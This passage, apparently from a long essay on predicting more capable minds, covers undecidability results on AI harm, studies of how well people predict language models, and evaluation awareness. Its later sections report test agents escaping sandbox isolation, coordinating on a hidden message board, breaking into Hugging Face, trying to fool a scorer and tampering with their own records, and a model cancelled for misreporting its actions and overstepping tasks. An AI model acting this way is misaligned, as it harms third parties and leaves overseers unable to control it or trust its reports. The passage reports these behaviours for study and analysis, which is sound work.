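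Of these results, this theorem is the closest to the claim that only an equal can predict a mind, because the predictor has to be about as complex as the most complex sequence it must handle. But something can be complex without being intelligent. For example, the record of a million coin tosses is more complex than many good chess programs. The theorem is also about learning every sequence of a given complexity, whereas people usually want to predict one particular machine.

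Legg also found that the sequences only a complex predictor can learn are practically impossible to compute. A single short program can learn every sequence whose nth digit, from some point on, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to produce. After seeing n digits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, then predicts the next digit with the first program, in a fixed order, that reproduces the digits so far. In principle, this short program would learn the output of any machine that could be built, however intelligent, provided that the output formed one fixed sequence. But after only 100 digits it would need about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps for its next guess, which would take a computer doing a billion billion steps a second around 2 × 10³⁵ years.

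People would also struggle to recognise a very powerful predictor if they had one. Legg proved that in any consistent system of axioms there is a level of complexity, probably around 1,000 bits, beyond which nobody can prove that any particular program learns all sequences up to that level. If such a proof existed, a short program could search through all possible proofs and print the first predictor proven to work. But by the earlier theorem, no short program can produce such a predictor. Legg concluded that work on very general predictors would have to become mainly experimental.

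### Whether a program will do harm

In the 1930s, Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to any property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. For example, no procedure can decide for every program whether it accepts exactly one password. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the program's text. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of whether a program's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting.

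In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) explain the idea with a trick similar to Legg's. Suppose a verifier could declare any AI program safe or unsafe. An opponent could write a program that runs a copy of the verifier on its own code. The program misbehaves if the verifier declares it safe and behaves well if the verifier declares it unsafe, so the verifier is wrong either way.

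Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, used Turing's result to prove that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will harm people. Their proof goes like this:

1. Suppose a procedure called Harm always decides correctly whether a given program, with given data, will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful.
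3. HaltHarm harms people if T stops, and otherwise it never gets to the harmful part.
4. Anyone could then find out whether T stops by applying Harm to HaltHarm. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every T and I, so Harm can't exist.

T might, for instance, check each even number above 2 and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. To know whether this version of HaltHarm is dangerous, an inspector would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been unable to prove or disprove for more than two centuries.

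No part of HaltHarm is intelligent. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, but so can an ordinary laptop with enough memory, and the theorem applies equally to the laptop. A more intelligent inspector would not help either. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that, as far as physicists can tell, no physical device can compute anything that an ordinary computer could not compute with enough time and memory. The proof therefore applies to the machine's equals and superiors as much as to people, so it doesn't support the view that an equal could predict what people can't.

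Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, programs that run on a simple imaginary computer and eventually stop after leaving as many marks as possible for their size. The record holder with five internal states follows a table of ten rules and stops after 47,176,870 steps, leaving 4,098 marks. Anyone who has the table can look up the program's next step, but could watch 47 million steps without learning whether it would ever stop. Predicting an outcome is therefore not always easier than predicting an action. It was easier with Deep Blue because people knew what result it was working towards.

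### What the proof leaves open

Turing's and Rice's theorems mean that every procedure fails on some program, but another procedure may work on that program. In 2016, nobody had been able to prove whether about forty machines of the busy beaver's size ever stopped. Volunteers settled the remaining cases in 2024 and proved that no machine of that size could beat the record holder. No general method can work for all programs, but the volunteers found arguments that worked for those machines.

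Gumbau Mezquita points out that Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies a single program may be safe even though a given system of axioms is too weak to prove it. But someone would have to show this for the program in question, and the harm-decision proof doesn't show it for any AI system.

Alfonseca and colleagues concede that people run billions of programs every day without any formal guarantee, and are confident for all practical purposes that these programs will do no great harm. They doubt that people could be equally confident about a superintelligence. They may well be right, but the theorem doesn't support their doubt, because it applies to everyday programs too. They also suggest that people might not know when superintelligent machines had arrived, because no procedure can decide for every program whether it displays superintelligence. By the same reasoning, no procedure can decide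 for every program whether it always wins at chess from a winning position, but CCRL still ranks hundreds of chess programs by having them play each other.

Melo and colleagues recommend building systems that people can check, instead of trying to check arbitrary ones. If a neural network always finishes its calculation and accepts inputs of L bits, a tester could in principle try all 2^L inputs. For a text of 100 characters at eight bits each, that is about 7 × 10²⁴⁰ inputs, far too many to test in practice. A filter needs less computation. A second program checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless standard answer. This limits the system's behaviour without anyone having to predict its answers, though the limit is only as reliable as the second program. The network also has to finish before its output can be checked. If a developer runs a language model in a loop where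 each output determines the next step, the loop may never end. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces it to stop after a fixed number of steps.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that checks like these cover only one fixed system. If systems can rewrite themselves, no procedure can decide in every case whether a safe one will still be safe after its next change. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate. His conclusion holds for a procedure that must work for every possible way of rewriting, but builders can choose a particular way, for example by keeping the filter where the system can't alter it. Gumbau Mezquita would say that such a system is no longer fully general. He has a point, but many builders may accept that loss.

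Fox objects that Rice's theorem alone doesn't settle whether people can decide if a machine keeps secrets, because that depends on how the machine works as well as on its outputs. For example, two programs can produce identical outputs even though one of them writes a secret in its memory, where somebody could read it, and then erases it. Fox accepts that the theorem applies to harm that depends only on outputs, and he expects containment to be undecidable anyway. His objection therefore narrows the earlier result but gives little reason to hope for a general test.

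Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that theorems of this type rule out 100% guarantees of security. That seems correct for general methods, but it does not rule out guarantees about carefully chosen designs, or 99.9% confidence about other designs.

### Players who react to each other

In the proofs so far, the program that defeats the predictor contains a copy of it. Foster and Young's *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) showed that prediction can also fail between players who see only each other's past actions. Its main example is matching pennies, in which players A and B each turn a penny to heads or tails at the same moment. A wins a prize from B if the pennies match, and B wins one from A if they differ.

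If the prize is always a dollar, both players should choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. Neither can predict the other's next penny, but both can predict the probability of heads, so their forecasts are as good as any forecast of a fair coin. Foster and Young then replace the dollar with snacks. B buys A an ice cream cone if both pennies show heads and a milk shake if both show tails. If the pennies differ, B wins a Coke or a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other likes each prize.

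Suppose B has alternated between heads and tails for ten days and is due to play tails. A expects tails and so plays tails. But if B is good at predicting A, she foresees this and plays heads, so A's forecast is wrong. Whenever one player can be sure what the other will do, the other has a reason to do something else. Both can predict well only if at least one of them chooses at random.

A perfectly rational player chooses at random only when both options seem exactly equally good. Suppose B values receiving chips at 1, receiving a Coke at 1.1 and buying either of A's prizes at −1. She is indifferent only if she thinks A will play heads with a probability of exactly 20/41, or about 48.8%. If she thinks it is 49%, she will certainly play tails. Her forecast depends on her initial beliefs and the history of the game, which have nothing to do with how much she likes Coke, so the probability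 that it is exactly 20/41 is zero.

This version of the argument assumes that the players think only about today's prize. Foster and Young proved a more general theorem for players who also care about the future, whatever they believe at the start and however they learn from what they see. In games of this kind, when the uncertainty about the prizes is small enough, at least one player never learns to predict the other, with probability one. This holds even under a lenient standard, which lets a player make occasional bad forecasts as long as the average error shrinks towards zero.

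Both players in the theorem are perfectly rational, but being equals doesn't help them predict each other. Knowing the other's tastes would help a player, but the theorem assumes he doesn't know them. A spectator can also predict better than the players can, because nobody reacts to what he expects. Foster and Young note that a spectator may find regularities in the players' average behaviour. For example, heads might come up about half the time in the long run, even though the players keep misjudging each other from day to day.

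### Turing's small program

An opponent that doesn't react can be just as hard to predict. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) considers the argument that people can't be machines because nobody has found the laws that govern their behaviour. Turing doubted that even a thousand years of observation would be enough to find such laws in every machine. As an example, he described a small program he had written for the computer at Manchester, which used only 1,000 units of storage and answered one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict its reply to a number they had not tried.

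A machine that answers once every two seconds would give about 16 billion answers in a thousand years. There are about 10¹⁶ sixteen-figure numbers, so an observer who recorded every answer would have covered fewer than two in a million of them.

About twenty answers could, in principle, be enough for the observer to identify the program. If each unit of storage held one binary digit, there were 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible programs, and each answer carries up to 53 bits of information. But the observer would have to search through some 10³⁰¹ programs, so the obstacle is time, as with Legg's short universal predictor. Someone with a copy of the program could predict every answer by running it. Someone who knew nothing about its contents could still predict that a sixteen-figure number would appear within two seconds.

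In the same paper, Turing wrote that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had calculated too little or too hurriedly. He thought people who believed that machines could never surprise anyone were making a mistake common among philosophers and mathematicians, that of assuming that once a mind knows a fact, it immediately knows everything that follows from it.

### Prediction at a coarser scale

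Physicists seldom need every detail of a system to predict its overall behavior. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of an office containing about 10²⁵ air molecules. Each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but people working there can still be confident that the air won't collect in one corner.

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested how far this approach works for processes with no shortcut, where finding the state after a million steps requires calculating every step. They used cellular automata, rows of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule gives each cell a new value based on its old value and those of its two neighbours. Some of the 256 possible rules produce patterns that soon settle down, while others produce patterns that look random.

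Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped neighbouring cells into blocks and gave each block a single symbol, which throws away detail. They then looked for a new rule that would work on the blocks alone. In symbols, it had to satisfy

C(A applied N times to x) = B applied once to C(x),

where x is any row of cells, A is the original rule, N is the number of cells in a block, C is the step that turns cells into blocks, and B is the new rule. Running the detailed process and then blurring the result must give the same answer as blurring first and running the simpler process.

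Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its cells into blocks of three and marked a block 1 only if all three cells were 1. The blocks then follow rule 128, under which a block stays 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. Each step of rule 128 covers three steps of rule 146. A run of nine blocks marked 1 shrinks to seven, five, three, one and then none. Someone who knows this can predict that none of those blocks will be solid after fifteen steps of rule 146, without calculating the pattern around them.

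They found a coarser description for 240 of the 256 rules. They didn't know whether they failed to find one for the other sixteen because of some deeper property or because the search needed more computing power than they had.

Some of the successes were modest. Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can, and it was the only one of the 256 rules for which anyone had proved that no general shortcut exists. *Prediction* describes it as relatively simple and predictable at the coarser scale, but this overstates the result. In the simplest coarse description, an observer can predict only that the pattern 01010 will not appear again after the start, which Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves called trivial.

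Leaving out detail therefore doesn't necessarily make a question easy to answer. No general method can determine whether any given program will ever stop, even though that question ignores almost everything else about the program. To be predictable, the answer has to depend on something that remains when the detail is left out, such as the shrinking runs in rule 146. For a goal-directed system such as Deep Blue, that is usually the goal. For other systems, people may have to search for it, and they may find only something they had no interest in knowing.

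### Probabilities for calculations nobody has finished

Turing's point about unfinished calculation raises the question of what a reasoner should believe before a calculation is finished. Ordinary probability theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the reasoner already knows everything that follows logically from what it knows. The amateur facing Deep Blue did not. *Logical Induction* (2016), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents a method that doesn't need this assumption. It assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, including statements about the results of calculations too long for it to run, and revises these probabilities as it computes further.

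*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a stock market. Each statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives a statement a probability of 50% one day, anyone may buy or sell its share for 50 cents that day. The reasoner's beliefs are acceptable if no trader who risks only a limited amount of money could make unlimited profits from them over time. The traders' strategies must run in polynomial time, which means that a computer can carry them out reasonably quickly.

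Suppose each calculation in a long series gives a single digit, and one result in ten is a 7, but no quick method can tell which ones. If the reasoner kept pricing "the next result is a 7" at 20 cents, a trader could sell one share for each calculation and make an average of 10 cents each time, forever. The rule forbids that, so the price must move towards 10 cents. If the digits followed a pattern that a quick program could write out, a trader could exploit that too, so the reasoner would have to learn the pattern. It often does so long before it could finish the calculations.

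People can therefore have reasonable expectations about a calculation that is too long for them, as somebody watching a faster machine needs to, but they may not learn much. A logical inductor that couldn't run Turing's Manchester program would probably give each possible last digit about 10%. Those probabilities would be calibrated but uninformative, like those of the observer who gave each of Deep Blue's twenty moves 5%. The guarantee also applies only in the long run, with no date by which the probabilities must be good. Legg's theorem still applies too, since a program that could calculate the reasoner's probabilities could always choose the less likely result.

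### What the theorems blame

In these proofs, prediction fails because the predictor is too simple to cover everything it has to, because the calculation would take too long, or because the system being predicted reacts. None of these proofs requires that system to be smarter than the predictor. It can be a reversed copy of the predictor, a table of ten rules, or a person who wants a bag of chips.

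A forecaster who faces a long calculation can use a faster computer, accept a less detailed answer or give probabilities. More computing may not help against an opponent that reacts to the forecast. The forecaster may do better to keep the forecast secret and avoid acting on it where the opponent can see. A system that cooperates can make the task easier, as in interactive proofs, where a weak checker tests a claim by questioning a much stronger prover.

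More intelligent machines may still be harder to predict in practice. They are likely to be more complex, to do more calculation for each answer and to be better at working out what their observers expect. The theorems don't establish how quickly prediction would become harder or how far better tools would compensate, so both have to be measured in experiments on real systems.

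## How well people predict language models, in tests and in use

Researchers have run some of these experiments on language models. In the simplest ones, people predict whether a model will get a question right, without predicting its answer. This is easier than predicting a model's actions, but people make the same judgement whenever they decide whether to give a model a task.

### Guessing the next answer from the last one

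Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people use a model's answer to one question to predict how it will do on another. Participants first estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The researchers drew 16,347 questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law and chemistry to puzzles chosen to be hard for language models. They collected 18,972 examples of these judgements.

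When the researchers paired questions at random, most participants did not change their estimate, so they trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's minds, and used more of those. Given one pair that had changed minds and one that hadn't, BERT correctly identified them 81% of the time. GPT-4, which had seen only ten examples, did so 64% of the time. BERT's predictions suggest that people learn more from a model's mistakes than from its successes. A wrong answer had a 46% chance of changing someone's estimate for another question, compared with 32% for a right answer.

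These inferences would often be sensible about a person, but they failed repeatedly with Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta. It worked out an economic quantity correctly and then got simple arithmetic wrong. It also kept track of football players swapping positions in one puzzle but failed to do so in an almost identical one. In both cases, people who saw the first answer had become more confident that the model would get the second right.

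To compare eight models, Vafa and colleagues needed estimates for many new pairs of questions, so they used BERT's predictions in place of people's. They scored each estimate as

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't, b is the estimated chance of a correct answer, and α sets how much wrong answers count. They averaged this over 500 pairs of questions and rescaled it so that a perfect score is 1. Setting α to 1 suits a user who relies on a model whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. Setting it to 99 suits one who wants to be 99% sure. The table shows four of the models.

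| Model | Score for a user who wants 50% confidence | Score for a user who wants 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models fit people's expectations better when mistakes matter little and worse when they matter a lot. Both halves of this conclusion are weaker than they look. Someone who gave every model a 60% chance of answering each question correctly would score 0.47 on a model that is right a third of the time and 0.57 on one that is right 85% of the time. Differences in the models' accuracy could therefore explain the whole spread in the first column, even if people had no idea which questions each model would get wrong.

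The score in the second column is close to the average doubt about questions that the model got wrong. For both Alpaca, the weakest model, and GPT-4, the strongest, the estimates gave those questions a little over a 60% chance of a correct answer, which is far too high. The difference between the two models is small, and 500 pairs are too few to draw much of a conclusion from it.

Vafa and colleagues also show that a better model can serve its users worse. For example, one model might do only arithmetic, while another does arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is easier. A user who tries the first will soon use it only for arithmetic, where it is always right. A user who sees the second succeed at multivariable calculus may trust it with all three subjects. If the user asks about each equally often, a third of its answers will be wrong, even though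 it is at least as good as the first model on every question.

The participants had seen only one answer, whereas regular users have seen hundreds. The models in the comparison are also several years old, and people have since had time to learn how such systems fail.

### Errors on easy questions

In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Lexin Zhou and colleagues asked whether any tasks are easy enough that people can trust a model with them. Models made fewer mistakes on questions that people found easy, but they made some at every level of difficulty. Larger and more heavily trained models were also less likely to avoid a question and more likely to give a plausible wrong answer, and people checking the answers often missed these errors. The results of *Humanity's First Exam*, described earlier, show that newer models still make some mistakes of this kind.

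*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a paper about using language models in place of people in research, suggests why people misjudge these models. Someone who can define "metaphor" can usually recognise one, so when a model gives a good definition, people expect it to recognise metaphors too. But models often define a concept well and then fail to recognise examples of it, which researchers call "potemkin understanding". A model may also do well on a scenario because its training text contained that scenario, and then its success is little evidence of how it will do on similar ones.

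None of these failures requires the model to be smarter than the person predicting it. As with the six self-driving cars described earlier, how well people can predict the model depends on whether its errors follow a pattern they know. If a model gets 90% of questions right and its failures are scattered at random, a user's best prediction is a 90% chance of a right answer on every question. The average logarithmic penalty is then 0.33 per question.

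Greater ability can make such a model easier to predict even if its errors stay just as scattered. The penalty falls to 0.06 at 99% accuracy. The user still can't tell which answers will be wrong, but only ten in a thousand will be, instead of a hundred, and the danger is that the user may stop checking.

### Motives and explanations

People also try to predict a model from what they think motivates it. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared people's guesses about what would motivate a model with the models' self-reports. The correlation was 0.39, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. People's ideas about what motivates other people correlated slightly better with the models' self-reports, at 0.47.

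The two sets of guesses were not significantly correlated, so each contained information the other lacked. Together they accounted for 43% of the variation in the models' reports, while the guesses about models accounted for about 15% on their own. People might have predicted the reports better if they had relied more on what they know about other people. But a model's account of its motives may not match what it does, and the correlations do not show that anyone could predict its actions.

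In 2023 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested whether people could use a model's explanation of one answer to predict its answers to related questions. For example, someone who reads the explanation that eagles can fly because all birds can will expect the model to answer that penguins can fly. The explanations often led to wrong predictions, and the ones that sounded more plausible did not lead to more accurate predictions.

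Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people more information for predicting them. But *This human study did not involve human subjects* notes that this reasoning can leave out features of a question that consistently change the answer, and that its accuracy varies considerably between tasks and models. Developers' reports also show differences between models. Anthropic found that the written reasoning of its model Claude Opus 4.8 was a good reflection of what the model then did. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra sometimes got past its monitors when OpenAI instructed it to. So a method of prediction that worked on one model may not work as well on the next.

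### Whether better models are harder to predict

In at least one respect, more capable models are easier to predict. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested whether an observer can predict a model's decisions from the probabilities it states, and the probabilities from its decisions. For example, if a model gives rain a 30% chance and its decisions follow from its beliefs, it will turn down a bet that is worth taking only when the chance of rain is above 40%. Predictions generally improved with the model's ability, and were much worse for less capable models.

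This result would be expected if more capable models are more consistent. An agent whose choices follow from its beliefs is easier to predict than one whose choices depend on how a question is worded, at least for someone who knows those beliefs. But the observer was a statistical model fitted to earlier answers, and the decisions were simple and could be varied by changing a number, such as the odds of a bet. People without such a tool might do much worse, and a long task with many possible next steps would be harder for both people and the statistical model to predict.

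These studies therefore don't support a general rule that better models are harder to predict. People were too confident about questions that both weak and strong models got wrong, and there is only slight evidence that they were more overconfident about the strong ones. The strongest reason for concern about newer models is that their behaviour in tests may be a poor guide to how they behave elsewhere.

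### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Anyone who uses a test to predict a model's behavior assumes that it will act much the same outside the test. This assumption is weaker if the model can distinguish tests from ordinary use.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures whether models can recognise a test, but not whether they tend to act on that recognition, because researchers don't yet have established ways to measure that tendency. It cites an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from ordinary use. Given one transcript of each type, the best of nine leading models would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For transcripts of agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps,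 the figure was 95%.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examined smaller models that anyone can download. The best scored 71%, below the 82% that the paper reports for people. Making a model ten times larger added only about seven percentage points. Training it to follow instructions added between five and seventeen points, and letting it reason before answering made no reliable difference. So a forecaster who knew only the next model's size could miss much of the change in score.

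Testers often search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that in 48% of samples GPT-5, released in 2025, reasoned about how it would be graded. In 14% it showed that it knew the test was about alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. According to Forkast, Apollo later found this kind of awareness in 43% of samples from a preliminary version of GPT-5.5, but in only 16% from GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer reports much more of it in GPT-6 Astra than in Sol. These figures do not form a single series or show a steady rise.

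Anthropic's models also show no simple trend. Anthropic reports significantly more remarks about being tested from Claude Sonnet 5 than from earlier models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 made fewer such remarks than Opus 4.5, but could often tell tests from real use without saying so.

If a model doesn't mention being tested, that is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. Researchers can also look for signs of awareness in a model's internal activity. hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports such signs for Claude Mythos Preview in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. The model also made about 30% more remarks about being tested than Opus 4.6 did. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to the model refusing more often and wording its refusals differently.

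A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave better in it. In Apollo's GPT-5 results, the model took fewer covert actions in samples where it showed more awareness of being tested, but differences between the test environments explained this. Some environments seem to have looked more like tests and also given less opportunity for misconduct. Anthropic thought that awareness affected Opus 4.8's behaviour only modestly, though it called the signs of awareness "trends worth watching".

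Even so, the possibility that models recognise tests makes good results harder to interpret. Suppose that half of all models would overstep their limits in use, and that a test catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. If a model passes, the chance that it would overstep falls from 50% to about 10%. Now suppose that the models that would overstep recognise the test and behave well in 80% of the cases where it would have caught them. A pass then lowers the chance only to about 46%, so the testers learn almost nothing from it. A failure still raises the chance to about 78%.

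Apollo reached a similar conclusion about real models. It judged that testing Opus 4.6 would yield little evidence about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, as quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*. Apollo also wrote that low rates of misbehaviour in GPT-6 Astra "do not provide substantial evidence" either way, because of the model's greater awareness.

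### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well agents can exploit flaws in software. To pass a task, an agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof of success. OpenAI had intended the agents to stay inside isolated virtual computers, without access to the internet or each other.

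OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had tested and validated this isolation. OpenAI also had some evidence about what one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, could do. Its safety report on the GPT-5.6 models said they could find weaknesses but had been unable to attack well-defended targets from start to finish on their own. The report also warned that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user intended. However, an unreleased research model of similar scale, which the report did not cover, did most of the damage.

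METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, sent two staff members to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. They reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had set up a message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also broke into OpenAI's own research systems.

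Nobody at OpenAI predicted this, though the company had some warning. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the system that the agents had misused and accidentally erased the message board. The people in charge of the rebuild did not know about the board or understand how much the agents' communication mattered, and the tests resumed. Better communication within the company would have helped more than greater intelligence, because someone who had put these observations together could have predicted that agents would try again, though probably not that they would attack Hugging Face.

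The agents' motive was also easy to misjudge. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had been looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR's investigators concluded in August that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a general way to produce the correct answer to any task. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer, and they wanted to fool that check. The scorer OpenAI used made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. In an account published the same day as METR's, OpenAI still called the search for solutions online a primary driver, though it also described the agents' mistaken belief about the scorer.

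METR had reasonable evidence for its view from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. But the investigators had only six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents they considered often unreliable, and could not question the main model. They also found that agents had tampered with some of the records in about 7% of the transcripts, though the tampering they saw consisted of small tests.

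In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, lists five things she had wrong before she began investigating. She had thought that a few agents escaped separately and that they wanted the answers. She had not expected some agents to risk failing their own tasks to help the group, or agents to go to great lengths to alter their own records. These events had already happened when she misjudged them, and predicting them beforehand would have been harder.

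Anyone could have correctly predicted that the agents would try to pass the test, but that prediction would have left out the side effects, as with the punctual courier. Predicting that they would succeed would have been wrong, at least for the period METR studied, when the agents found no general way to fool the scorer.

In hindsight, the trouble was concentrated in tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the others. The agents responsible had also used an unusually large amount of reasoning. Forecasters could use such facts to judge where similar behaviour is likely.

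The model's behavior also depended on the setting. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would try to compromise its surroundings during ExploitGym tasks. With the instructions and supporting software used in ChatGPT, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100. Ordinary use could therefore have misled people about how the model would behave in the test. Predicting from a single agent would also have been unreliable, because a few refused to take part and called the attack unethical, while more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board soon joined in.

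Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta misjudged their tests. Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack, both companies said their models had broken into real systems during pre-release tests.

### New tests and a cancelled release

After the incident, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its products, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol.

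These results suggest an improvement, but they may overstate it. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on LessWrong, argues that Astra could pass many of the published tests without being better aligned, because it may detect that it is being tested. OpenAI later added a warning to its safety report that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that Astra is reliable in every setting. The simulation covers a wide range of realistic coding work, so it is better evidence about those tasks than a single test, but weaker evidence about new kinds of work.

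OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but cancelled the release in late September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model did not accurately disclose what it had done in some internal tests, and that it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. Press reports did not name the evaluations, so it is unclear whether either was the test that GPT-6 Astra had passed every time.

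Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. The persistence that makes an agent useful can also lead it to overstep. Anyone who predicted that a more capable model would behave better would have been wrong about this version. OpenAI said it would investigate the cause, so it did not fully understand the change either.

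This time, though, the company learned of the problem before the model reached users. It didn't need to predict any particular action, only to see that the model overstepped too often. Bad results are also easier to trust than good ones when a model may recognise a test, because a model trying to look good is unlikely to misbehave. But GPT-6.1 was not released to the public, so nobody can check how often it would have overstepped in ordinary use.

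## Forecasting abilities beyond the human range

OpenAI could judge GPT-6.1 by testing it. Anyone forecasting what the next model, or one five years from now, will be able to do has to work from the computing power that developers will use or the scores of earlier models.

### From computing power to skills

Developers train a language model by having it predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. They measure its error with the logarithmic penalty described earlier, averaged over the tokens. As developers use more computing power, this error falls along a smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a well-known one to the results of more than 400 training runs:

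L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the average error, N is the number of adjustable values in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training text. The other symbols are constants. E is the error that an unlimited model trained on unlimited text would still make, because nobody can be certain how a sentence will continue. It corresponds to the penalty of 0.61 that even a perfect forecaster of the biased coin receives. With the constants Hoffmann and colleagues found, ten times the computing power removes about 30% of the error above E, provided developers divide it well between a larger model and more text.

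A developer trains some small models, fits a curve to their errors and extends it to predict the error of a much larger model. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power.

Users care about whether a model finishes a task, though, and a small change in average error can make a large difference to that. Suppose a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task in about 12% of attempts. At 95% it finishes 36%, and at 99% it finishes 82%. The model has improved steadily at single steps, but anyone who measures only finished tasks will think it has suddenly acquired a skill. A forecaster could allow for this if all steps were equally hard and none could be avoided.

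OpenAI also tried to forecast particular skills. It successfully predicted GPT-4's results on most of a set of programming exercises by extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. But larger models had been doing worse on a test that asks whether a bet was wise at the time, regardless of how it turned out, and GPT-4 reversed that trend.

### Extending a line

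Most public forecasts leave out computing power and extend a line through the results of past models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains one of the best-known lines. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs an AI agent six times on each task and checks the runs for cheating. It then fits a curve, which one can write as

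P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b),

where P is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. If b is 1, an agent with a four-hour horizon has a two-in-three chance on a two-hour task and an 80% chance on a one-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour. These are human times. The agents usually finish several times faster.

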